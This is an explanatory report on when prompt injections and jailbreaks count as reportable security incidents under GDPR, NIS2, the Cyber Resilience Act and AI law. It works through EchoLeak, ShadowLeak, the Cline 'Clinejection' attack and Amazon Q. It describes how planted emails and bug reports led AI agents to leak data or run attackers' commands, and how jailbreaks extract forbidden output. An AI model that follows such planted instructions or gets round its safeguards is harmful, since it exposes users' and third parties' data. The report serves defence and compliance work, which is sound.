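# When a prompt injection or jailbreak becomes a reportable security incident

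## Prompt injection, jailbreaks and the duty to report

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are two ways of using text to make an AI system misbehave. Both work on large language models, the programs that generate the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. A jailbreak is prompting by a user that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. Companies now connect these models to mailboxes, files, web browsers and code, so an attack that once produced a rude answer can now cause a model to send a document to a stranger. Laws in the European Union and the United States require companies to report some of these failures to authorities, customers or investors, and leave many others to the companies' judgement. Whether a company must report an attack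 depends mostly on what the attack achieved, and much less on whether it was a prompt injection or a jailbreak.

### Two attacks and whom they harm

According to the timeline in IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, researchers at the company Preamble discovered prompt injection in May 2022 and told OpenAI in confidence. The data scientist Riley Goodside made it public that September, and the programmer Simon Willison named it a day later. This was direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the text into the system. In February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places the text in material that the system will read, such as an email, a web page or a bug report. Because the system opens this material itself, the attacker needs no account or password.

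People have confused prompt injection with jailbreaking from the start, as Willison (2024) complained. Willison's definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, separate them by target. Prompt injection is an attack on an application that combines its developer's trusted instructions with somebody else's untrusted text, while jailbreaking is an attack on the safety filters inside the model. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) instead defines a jailbreak by its aim of getting round restrictions on output, and also counts jailbreaking among the techniques for indirect injection. Blue41's *Prompt injection 101*, from KU Leuven in Belgium, describes jailbreaking as a goal and prompt injection as a method that can serve it.

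These definitions do not quite agree, and a customer who persuades a shop's chatbot to ignore its standing instructions and produce forbidden text has arguably committed both a prompt injection and a jailbreak. For reporting, it is more useful to ask who is harmed. A third party carries out an indirect injection, and NIST observes that the victim is often the system's own user. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so any harm falls on someone outside the conversation, such as a person whose likeness appears in a fake image. One exception is a direct injection in which the user attacks the company that runs the system, by getting an agent (a model that can take actions as well as write) to run commands on the company's machines.

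### Why a model cannot keep instructions apart from data

Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection. Attackers could type commands in SQL, the database's language, into a form on a web page, and the database would run them. Programmers fixed this by passing the visitor's input to the database separately from the commands, so that the database never treats the input as a command.

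A language model has no such slot. It receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the email or web page that the user wants read as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts each new token from the whole sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C concluded that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one databases got.

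Developers try to rebuild the boundary by labeling each piece of text with its source and training models to give a web page less authority than a user. The labels are less reliable than one would hope because, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), models infer who is speaking more from how a text sounds than from its label. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security jargon, a deputy is a program that holds permissions on its owner's behalf, and a confused deputy uses them for somebody who has no right to them. The practical advice is to put hard limits on what the system can do, because nobody can guarantee whose instructions it will follow.

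Such attacks succeed less often against newer models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition against 13 models of the 2025 generation. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could read the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so real attackers should succeed less often. According to Anthropic's figures for the later Claude Opus 5, reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios for its browser agent, and the success rate on a more general test was 2.0% after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the previous model.

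That is a large improvement, but an assistant that reads strangers' email all day gives attackers so many attempts that even a small success rate still produces victims. OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and likened it to scams aimed at people.

### One assistant, two failures

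Suppose the staff of an accountancy firm use an AI assistant that can read their mail, open the shared drive and send messages. A stranger sends one of the accountants an email containing instructions for the assistant. When she asks for a summary of her unread mail, the assistant reads the stranger's email, follows the instructions and sends a client's tax file to an outside address. She still gets her summary, and has no reason to think anything went wrong.

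On Thursday a colleague spends his lunch hour trying to get the same assistant to write something its developer has forbidden, such as a guide to building a weapon, and eventually it does. If he acts on the guide, somebody may get badly hurt, and the developer would certainly want to know that its safeguards failed. But none of the firm's files have moved, no record has changed, and the assistant still works for everybody, so a security officer would find no damage to the firm's data.

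### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists would distinguish Monday from Thursday by asking whether there was a security incident, which is an event that compromises at least one of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or the systems that hold it. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data. Integrity means that data and systems stay as their owners intended and do what their owners want. Availability means that they work when someone needs them.

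Monday's leak compromised confidentiality. An injection can also damage integrity without leaking anything. In a demonstration that OpenAI published, a user asked the company's browser agent for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. The OECD-hosted post *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same* lists among AI security incidents a case in which fraudulent prompts allegedly caused a trading agent to hand over 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency. An injection can also damage availability by setting an assistant to an endless task, or by stopping it from using its search tool by telling it that it isn't allowed to, which leaves the user with a product that does not work.

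Thursday's guide does not compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. NIST added a category for such cases, "misuse enablement", which it lists as an attacker's goal alongside the three traditional ones.

The US statutory definition given in NIST's glossary entry *Computer Security Incident* offers some support for treating jailbreaks as security incidents. It covers events that jeopardise confidentiality, integrity or availability, and also violations of law, of security policies or of "acceptable use policies", which are an organisation's rules on what people may do with its systems. Someone who jailbreaks a commercial model has nearly always broken its developer's rules of use. Read literally, then, the definition includes every successful jailbreak, however trivial the output. That reading is too broad. Congress wrote the definition for the information systems of federal agencies,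 and a definition does not by itself oblige anyone to report anything.

Industry usage is looser still. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) classifies prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking together as deployment incidents. This makes sense for a team that has to respond to all three, but it is little help in deciding whether to notify a regulator. Governments sometimes act without waiting for the three-part test. In 2026, a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 became a matter of US export control.

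### From vulnerability to breach

Much of the confusion in public accounts of these attacks comes from using one word for several stages. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has done so. The accountancy firm's assistant had one before the stranger wrote anything, and so did Microsoft's Copilot in the case of EchoLeak, a flaw that could leak data but has no known victim. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has a separate label for this stage. Its entry on OpenAI's warning about prompt injection in its browser, *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025), classed the situation as an "AI hazard", meaning that it could plausibly lead to harm.

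The glossary of CISA (2020), the US cybersecurity agency, defines an attack as an attempt, so the stranger's email was an attack from the moment it was sent and would have been one even if the assistant had ignored it. Failed attempts are extremely common. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, only 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded, or about 3%. A law that required a report of every attempt would overwhelm its regulator. NIST also uses a broader term, "event", for any observable occurrence in a system, such as the arrival of an email.

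An attempt becomes a security incident when it compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability. Some of the definitions that NIST collects require actual or imminent jeopardy, while others accept "potential" jeopardy, which might include a serious flaw that nobody has used. The definition in the OECD-hosted post is narrower and treats all security incidents as harm events. A company that fixed a dangerous flaw before anyone used it could therefore have had an incident under some of these definitions but not others.

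"Breach" is narrower still in its legal sense. In EU data protection law, a personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to personal data being lost, altered, disclosed or accessed. The client's tax file contains personal data, so Monday's leak was a personal data breach as well as an incident. If the assistant had sent out the firm's confidential price list instead, that would have been an incident but not a personal data breach.

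In practice, it is often hard to find out which stage an attack reached. In 34 of the competition's 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer to the user gave no sign of it, and thousands of attacks met that standard. A user in the accountant's position would not know about such an attack, so she could not report it. David C recommends that operators keep enough records to spot suspicious activity, potentially including all of the model's inputs and outputs and every use it makes of other software. Without such records, a firm that learns of a vulnerability in its assistant cannot tell whether anyone exploited it, and therefore whether an incident occurred.

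### Who reports, and to whom

Three parties matter in nearly every case: the developer, which makes the model; the deployer, which runs a system built on it; and the victim, which suffers the harm. One organisation can hold more than one role. The accountancy firm, for example, deploys the assistant and is also a victim of the stranger, as is the client whose file he now has. Often another company sits between the developer and the deployer, buying access to a model and selling the finished assistant.

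After Monday's leak, the firm would probably have to report to the data protection authority, and perhaps write to the client. The company that sold the assistant may have to tell cybersecurity authorities that attackers are exploiting its product. If either company is publicly traded and the damage is large enough, it must also tell its investors. The model's developer may not have to report anything, even though the model's behaviour let the stranger in. After Thursday's jailbreak, the firm has no breach to report. Only the developer might have to report, under the newer laws on AI safety, and then only for failures far more serious than a text on one man's screen. An outside researcher who finds a flaw can tell the developer, but normally doesn't have to.

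Someone at the company has to decide that an event is an incident before any of these duties can take effect. In CoSAI's sample division of labour, the incident commander, who runs the response, is accountable for declaring an incident. The legal department is only informed of that decision, though it is accountable for external communication. Informing lawyers after the declaration is odd in AI cases, because whether an event counts as an incident is so often a legal question.

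A report's contents should also depend on its purpose. The OECD-hosted post argues that a report about an attacker needs details that a report about an accident does not, such as the type of vulnerability and how widely attackers know of it. If few people know of it, publishing the details before a fix exists may do more harm than good. A confidential report to an authority and a public statement to investors may therefore describe the same event in very different detail.

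The duties fall into five families, and one event can set off several of them.

| Family of duty | Who usually reports, and to whom | Trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data protection (such as the EU's GDPR) | The organisation in charge of the data, to the data protection authority and sometimes the people affected | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |
| Cybersecurity (such as the EU's NIS2 directive) | Operators of essential and important services, to national cybersecurity authorities | A security incident with a significant effect on the service or on others |
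| Product security (such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act) | The maker of the software or device, to EU and national cybersecurity authorities | Active exploitation of a vulnerability in the product, or a severe incident affecting its security |
| Securities law (such as US stock market rules) | A listed company, to investors through a public filing | A cybersecurity incident important enough to matter to a reasonable investor |
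| AI safety law (such as the EU AI Act and US state laws on frontier AI) | Developers of the most capable models and providers of high-risk systems, to state or EU authorities | A "critical safety incident" in the US state laws, or a "serious incident" in the EU AI Act |

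## EchoLeak: a data-leaking flaw with no known victim

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, told Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data. Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other Office programs, and it can read the mail and files its user can read. The attack was an indirect prompt injection. An outsider sent an employee an email, and when the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, the assistant could pass internal data to the outsider. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak and called it "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click on anything.

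Microsoft made the first repairs in April and completed the fix in May, according to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025). Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software vulnerabilities, and Aim Labs released its research. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

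Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a working product. The attack worked on a product that thousands of businesses used, but the researchers who reported it are the only people known to have carried it out.

### Why Microsoft treated it as a security flaw

Microsoft handled EchoLeak much as it would handle a flaw in Windows, because the attack could give someone without permission access to confidential data. One could also describe it as bad behaviour by a model, since Copilot followed a stranger's text that it should only have read, but the loss would have been the same if a programmer's mistake had caused it. The catalogue entry, as reproduced by Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE, *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025), reads like an entry for any other leak. It classes the flaw as command injection,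 which "allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network".

The repair was also ordinary security work. Several of the safeguards that failed were software around the model, such as input and output filters, so engineers could close this leak without first building a model that never follows instructions from untrusted sources.

Microsoft could also score the flaw using CVSS, the standard measure of a vulnerability's severity. Scores run from 0 to 10 and combine how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how badly doing so would harm confidentiality, integrity and availability. A flaw that would harm none of the three scores zero, so a model that merely writes something offensive would score zero.

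Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 (critical). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both scores reflect an attack that works over a network and needs neither an account nor any action by the user. For an attack that easy, the scoring formula gives 7.5 when the flaw seriously harms confidentiality, does no other harm, and affects only the vulnerable component. It gives 9.3 when the damage also spreads to other components and integrity suffers slightly. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists the values behind 9.3 for a later Copilot flaw with the same score. Neither score depends on whether anyone has exploited the flaw, so a customer who read "9.3, critical" in June 2025 could not tell from it whether they had anything to report.

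Most CVE entries exist so that customers know to install an update, but this one had no update to install. Microsoft said it published the entry "to provide further transparency", according to its advisory, copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Data protection law did not require Microsoft to publish the flaw, and many customers might never have heard of it if the company had not chosen to do so.

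### Similar leaks before and after

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 that closely resembled EchoLeak. An email caused the assistant to collect sensitive information from the user's inbox, but the data leaked only if the user clicked a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and within about six months Aim Labs had found EchoLeak, which required no click.

Willison (2025) wrote in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the same kind of leak had already appeared in a dozen products. According to Willison, a system is exposed whenever it can access private data, read text that an attacker can write, and send data out. An office assistant needs the first two abilities to be useful, because people want it to read their files and incoming mail. Vendors therefore have to find and block every way that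 data could leak out.

ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and can connect to a user's Gmail account, had a comparable flaw known as ShadowLeak. Researchers reported it in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. CVE-2025-59252, the other Copilot flaw with a score of 9.3, followed in October, and neither it nor ShadowLeak has a known victim.

Microsoft was still publishing advisories about Copilot data leaks in 2026. In one, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, it again told customers that they did not need to do anything. "Information disclosure" also covers leaks that do not involve prompt injection, so the advisory is weak evidence that the exact EchoLeak attack persists. But it does mean that Copilot could still disclose data to people who should not have it about a year after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak.

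### When a leak becomes a personal data breach

Under Article 4(12) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, a personal data breach can result from an accident or a crime. Copilot's permission to read the files does not matter, because the outsider had no permission to receive them.

The definition requires actual loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or access to it, so on the facts Microsoft published, none of its customers had to notify anyone about EchoLeak.

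After a breach, an organisation's duties depend on whether it is a controller or a processor of the data. The controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A company that gives its staff Copilot is normally the controller of its customer records, with Microsoft as its processor.

Under Article 33, the controller must notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The controller does not have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to create a risk to people's rights and freedoms, as summarised in Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. The processor must tell the controller about any breach without undue delay, whatever the level of risk.

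Article 34 also requires the controller to tell the people whose data was involved, but only if the breach is likely to put them at *high* risk. The controller doesn't have to tell them if the stolen data is unreadable, for example through strong encryption, or if it has since taken steps that remove the high risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, the controller can make a public announcement instead.

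### A leak at a firm of 200 people

Suppose a travel agency in Seville with 200 staff had received an EchoLeak email before Microsoft fixed the flaw. At 3 p.m. on a Tuesday, its IT manager confirms that Copilot sent the attacker the names, phone numbers and passport numbers of 60 customers. The travel agency is the data controller, and the GDPR does not exempt small firms from breach notification. Its supervisory authority is the Spanish data protection agency, the AEPD.

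| Who tells whom | By when | What the notice contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agency tells the AEPD | Without undue delay and, where feasible, by Friday at three | The nature of the breach, with the kinds and approximate numbers of people and records where possible; a contact person; the likely consequences; the measures taken or planned |
| The agency tells the 60 customers, if the risk to them is high | Without undue delay | The nature of the breach in plain language, a contact person, the likely consequences and the measures taken or planned |
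| Microsoft tells the agency, if Microsoft learns of the breach | Without undue delay | No fixed list in Article 33, though the contract may set one |

The agency should write to the customers. A criminal with a customer's name, phone number and passport number can attempt identity fraud, or call the customer pretending to be the agency. Encryption doesn't protect the customers here, because Copilot read the records and passed them on in unencrypted form. If the attacker had obtained only the office phone numbers of a few hotel managers, the agency could reasonably have told only the AEPD, or perhaps nobody.

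By Friday the agency may know little more than it did on Tuesday. Article 33 lets a controller send information in phases, and a controller that misses the 72-hour deadline can still report if it explains the delay. The agency must also keep a record of the facts, the effects and its response, as it would have to even for a breach too minor to report.

Aim Labs would have no duty to notify anyone under these articles, because it was neither controller nor processor of the agency's data. Microsoft would not have to notify the AEPD about the agency's customers, but if it investigated and found the same leak at other companies, it would have to notify each of those companies.

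### Whether a firm can be aware of a leak it cannot see

The travel agency's case is easy because its IT manager found the leak. Reddy and Gujral note that a victim of EchoLeak would have seen no sign that data had left. ShadowLeak could be even harder to detect because the data went out from OpenAI's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis* observes that the leak therefore might not show up in the user's browser or in the monitoring on a company's own computers.

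The 72 hours run from when a company becomes aware of a breach, so a company could suffer such a leak without the period ever starting. In its Guidelines 9/2022, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, regards a controller as aware once the controller has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. A company that receives a warning may investigate briefly before the 72 hours start, but it must begin investigating promptly.

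The agency can be reasonably certain of a leak without a log entry that shows the data leaving. A customer might report a call from a fraudster who knew a passport number that only the agency held. The attacker's email might still be in an employee's mailbox, and the provider's records might show which files the assistant opened when it read that email. If Microsoft told the agency about the leak, the Board would treat the agency as aware from that moment.

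News of the vulnerability is not enough on its own to make an incident reportable. A company that read about EchoLeak in June 2025 learned that its data had been at risk for months and that Microsoft had found no exploitation. It had to take much of this on trust, because Microsoft held many of the relevant records. But Article 28 of the GDPR requires processors to help controllers meet their breach duties, so the company could ask Microsoft in writing what it had checked and whether the check covered the company's account.

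The difficult in-between case is one where the agency finds the email and finds that Copilot read it, but cannot establish whether any data left its systems. Lawyers could argue about whether that amounts to reasonable certainty. It is sensible to send the AEPD a provisional notice, because waiting for proof that may not exist carries more legal risk than reporting. Under the Board's guidelines, there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach.

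A company that keeps no records will rarely become certain that data leaked, so an authority may be unable to show that it reported a breach late. The authority could still penalise the company for being unable to detect the leak. Article 32 of the GDPR requires security suited to the risk, and the law's preamble calls for checking whether the company had measures in place to establish immediately whether a breach had occurred.

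The AEPD has come closer than most authorities to addressing injected agents directly. In February 2026 it published version 1.1 of its 71-page guide, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, which lists prompt injection among the threats from "unauthorised processing". The guide describes zero-click attacks by email and injections that make an agent delete files or block access to them, which would be breaches of availability. The AEPD warns separately of leaks in which an agent gives away confidential information in small pieces, through answers that each look harmless and set off no alarm.

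The guide puts responsibility on the controller. Users and human supervisors may also have duties, but these "cannot replace the obligatory diligence of the data controller" in designing the processing and choosing the agent. The agency in Seville could not defend itself by blaming the employee who asked Copilot the question. The AEPD also tells organisations to assume failures will happen and to plan how to manage them. The guide is an introduction and does not rule on any company's conduct, so it leaves open how the AEPD would judge a leak that nobody could see.

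The guide also lists excessive retention of data, including data in activity logs, as a threat, and notes that an attacker who gets into an agent's logs can take personal data from them. Companies need logs to discover breaches, but they also have good reason not to keep them for long. Five months passed between Aim Labs' report of EchoLeak and the flaw's publication, so a customer that deleted its Copilot records after 30 days would have had, at most, a few weeks of records from before the repair. Companies that use such assistants should probably keep a limited record of what the assistant opened and where it sent data for much longer than they keep the full text of conversations.

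### Plans to change the 72-hour rule

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the notification rule as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposal would extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. According to LexBlog (2025), a controller would have to notify the authority only of a breach "likely to result in a high risk", whereas today it must notify unless a risk is unlikely. The European Data Protection Board would prepare a common template for the notices.

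The extra day has attracted more attention than it deserves, and the higher threshold would matter more. Hickman, a lawyer whose comments White & Case (2026) published, welcomed the extra day but expected "very little difference for most companies", because a first notice can only be a rough account. It would help even less with hidden leaks, because the difficulty is noticing them, and the deadline doesn't start until someone does. Under the higher threshold, the agency in Seville would still have to report the passport numbers, but many smaller leaks would never reach an authority. Authorities would then see fewer of the minor cases from which they might learn how often assistants leak data.

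The member states agreed on their negotiating position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026. They too want longer deadlines and a review of which breaches companies must report, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). They also want companies to report through national entry points instead of the single EU entry point the Commission proposed.

None of this is law yet, so a company that discovers a leak through its assistant still has 72 hours to report it. Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only when the Parliament has its own position, which KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) forecast for February 2027. It may take longer. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reported in December 2026 that the Parliament had paused its talks over a split in its largest group, the centre-right EPP.

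## The attack on the coding tool Cline: altered software reaches users

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, an unknown person published an unauthorized new version of Cline, an open-source AI tool that writes and edits code. Cline's makers had recently celebrated five million installations. The attacker altered the command-line version, which programmers install from npm, a public library of software packages. Everyone who installed the altered version also got OpenClaw, an AI agent they had not asked for.

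According to Cline's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the altered version differed from the previous release only in an added script that installed OpenClaw. The attack did not affect Cline's extensions for code editors. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and flagged the altered one as obsolete seven minutes later, about eight hours after it had appeared. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The number of people affected is probably lower, because automated systems also download packages. But some people did install the altered version, since Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

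OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline found no evidence that the attack had exposed users' data, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. On those facts, there was no personal data breach, but whoever added that script could just as easily have added one that stole passwords.

### The warnings before the attack

Adnan Khan, the security researcher who had warned Cline, describes what happened in *Clinejection* (2026). On 21 December 2025, Cline began using an AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort incoming bug reports. The agent had permission to run commands, and anyone with an account on GitHub, where Cline develops its code, could file a report. Khan found that text planted in a report could make the agent run an attacker's commands. From there, the attacker could reach the tokens, or software passwords, that Cline used to publish its releases. This was an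 indirect prompt injection, like EchoLeak, but it put the product itself at risk.

Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January and tried three more times over the following weeks, once by messaging Cline's chief executive, but received only a ticket number. Khan published the findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent the same day.

On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they held Cline publishing credentials that still worked, and Khan passed this on to Cline. Cline replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and checked every release since December, and that users did not need to do anything. But it had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On the 17th somebody used that token to publish an altered release, and Cline afterwards admitted the mistake to Khan. StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the release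 14 minutes after it appeared, but Cline took nearly eight hours to correct it.

### How firmly the injection is tied to the stolen token

Cline confirmed that the intruder used a compromised token. How the intruder got it is less certain.

Several facts suggest that the intruder used the bug-report agent. Khan had tested the injection on a copy of Cline's project, and it worked. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly release process failed in ways that resembled the traces left by an attack tool Khan had published earlier. The anonymous message arrived a week before the attack. But none of this shows that a planted report made the agent reveal the token. Khan considered the agent the most obvious path but called the intruder's way in "unclear", and Cline's advisory does not explain how the intruder obtained the token.

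Other accounts are more confident than this evidence allows. Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that the attacker "exploited the same flaw". The newsletter *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* adds that the attacker found Khan's demonstration of the flaw before Khan announced it, which would explain why the odd failures began before 9 February. The AI Incident Database more cautiously writes "reportedly". Injection is the most likely explanation, and an official report should describe it as likely.

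### The Amazon Q extension and why security law fits

Seven months earlier, an intruder had got altered code into Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant for the editor VS Code. According to *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division AWS, a token with overly broad permissions let the intruder add code to the extension's public source, and version 1.84.0 automatically included it. A syntax error stopped the code from working. AWS called it "malicious code" and did not mention a prompt. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) records that the code was meant to call Amazon Q's command-line tool. The case is commonly described as a malicious prompt shipped inside a product, which is plausible because people instruct such tools with prompts, but neither record confirms it.

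The Cline attacker probably got in through an AI agent, whereas the Amazon attacker got in with an ordinary credential and apparently hoped to use the AI on customers' machines.

AWS first said that someone had "attempted" a change and that it had not affected users, in a notice copied in thenote.app's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). In a revised bulletin dated two days later, AWS acknowledged that the code had gone out to customers. Phased reporting, as under the GDPR, allows for such corrections.

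Both cases fit security law easily. The software had lost its integrity, someone had used credentials without permission, and the altered product reached people who had no connection to the original weakness. A regulator can establish these facts without deciding whether a model's output was acceptable.

As with EchoLeak, the severity ratings are a poor guide to what happened. Cline's advisory rates its release "low" and has no CVE identifier, even though the unwanted software reached users. Amazon Q's broken code, by contrast, scored 5.1 out of 10.

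### Two European reporting duties

If the Cline attack happened today, two EU cybersecurity laws might require a report. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products, and its reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026. The NIS2 directive covers organisations whose services are essential or important to society and the economy (Mayer Brown, 2024). The two laws have similar reporting deadlines (Truesec, *CRA Reporting Starts on 11 September*).

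| | Cyber Resilience Act | NIS2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | Manufacturers of software and devices supplied commercially in the EU | Essential and important organisations, including cloud providers of medium size or larger |
| What they report | An actively exploited vulnerability in the product, or a severe incident affecting its security | A significant incident affecting their services |
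| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notice | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | For a vulnerability, 14 days after a fix or workaround is available; for an incident, one month after the fuller notice | One month after the fuller notice |
| Recipient | The national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through one online platform | The national incident response team or supervising authority |

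The EU's Cyber Resilience Act defines both reporting triggers. A vulnerability is actively exploited when there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it has put, or could put, malicious code into the product or a user's systems.

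The Act's preamble exempts flaws that researchers find in good faith. Even under today's rules, Khan's report of 1 January would therefore not have obliged Cline to notify the authorities during the weeks when it could have fixed the flaw.

### Cline under the Cyber Resilience Act

The altered release would count as a severe incident. The preamble gives a nearly identical example, in which an attacker introduces malicious code into the channel through which a manufacturer releases security updates. The release would count even if Cline objected that OpenClaw is not malicious, because OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) lists the release as malicious code and the Act's test also covers what an incident *could* lead to. Amazon Q's broken code would qualify too, because it had entered the product even though it could not run.

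It is harder to show that anyone exploited a vulnerability in the product. The European Commission's July 2026 guidance, summarised in Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), treats a manufacturer's systems for building software as internal, and so outside the product. An agent that sorts bug reports is presumably also outside it. If so, the attacker exploited a weakness in Cline's operations, and the incident would be the only basis for the duty to report.

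The guidance gives "becoming aware" the same meaning as in data protection law, so the 24 hours start once the manufacturer is reasonably certain. Cline must have known by 11:23 a.m. on 17 February, when it published the clean version. It would then have had to send an early warning by the same time on the 18th, stating at least whether it suspected a malicious act. A fuller notice, with an initial assessment and any measures taken, would have been due by the 20th. The final report, due within a month of that notice, would have to give the incident's severity, impact and likely cause, so Cline could file it without proving how the token was stolen. Cline would also have to inform affected users.

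An authority might argue that the 24-hour period began earlier. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* warns that a customer complaint or a media report can start it. The anonymous message of 10 February was a warning that an outsider could publish software as Cline, and that ability is arguably a severe incident even before any altered release appears. Cline investigated and wrongly concluded that it had fixed the problem. It is unclear whether an honest mistake of this kind would postpone the deadline.

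All of this assumes that Cline's makers are a "manufacturer", which is uncertain because Cline is open source. The Act covers free software only when someone supplies it commercially. According to Orrick, that includes charging for the software or using it to make money from other products or services, but not merely offering paid support separately. If a company offers both a paid version and an almost identical free one, the guidance treats it as only a "steward" of the free version, meaning an organisation that sustains an open-source project. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that stewards do not have to report until 11 December 2027. Authorities cannot fine them even after that date.

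Cline's duty to report today would therefore depend on how its makers earn money, even though the danger to the people who downloaded the tool is the same either way. They would probably have to report if they use the free tool to sell something else, such as access to AI models, but probably not if it is simply the free edition of a paid product.

Hosting the package would not by itself require npm to report. Khan or StepSecurity could report voluntarily, but only by contacting a national team or ENISA directly, because the new platform does not yet accept voluntary reports.

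### NIS2 and the people who installed it

NIS2 is less likely to apply to Cline's makers, because a program that people download and run themselves is not a cloud service. NIS2 could cover any online service they also run if it counts as cloud computing and the company is at least medium-sized.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) defines significant incidents for cloud providers and several other digital businesses. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of the company's annual turnover, whichever is lower. For a cloud provider, an incident is also significant if the service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or if a suspected malicious act compromises data related to the service.

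The malicious-act test has no minimum number of users. If a criminal had used EchoLeak to take one customer's files from Copilot, Microsoft might have had to report the theft under NIS2, even though only the customer would have had to notify the data protection authority.

Organisations that installed the altered Cline might have duties too. Suppose a programmer at a large hospital in Lyon had installed it. NIS2 covers hospitals, but the Commission's detailed thresholds do not, so the hospital would ask whether the incident could severely disrupt its services, cause it serious financial loss or do considerable damage to others. If the unwanted agent was on only one laptop and the programmer removed it the same afternoon, the incident would not meet that test. But if the laptop held passwords for patient systems and somebody had used the agent to reach them, the hospital would have to send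 an early warning within 24 hours.

### Whether the model or its permissions were the vulnerability

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. Read literally, that includes a model's tendency to follow planted text. In Khan's tests, the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, followed the planted instructions every time. The same model had a low failure rate in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. The two results are compatible because the competition's rate counted many attacks that never worked, while Khan was repeating an attack that had worked.

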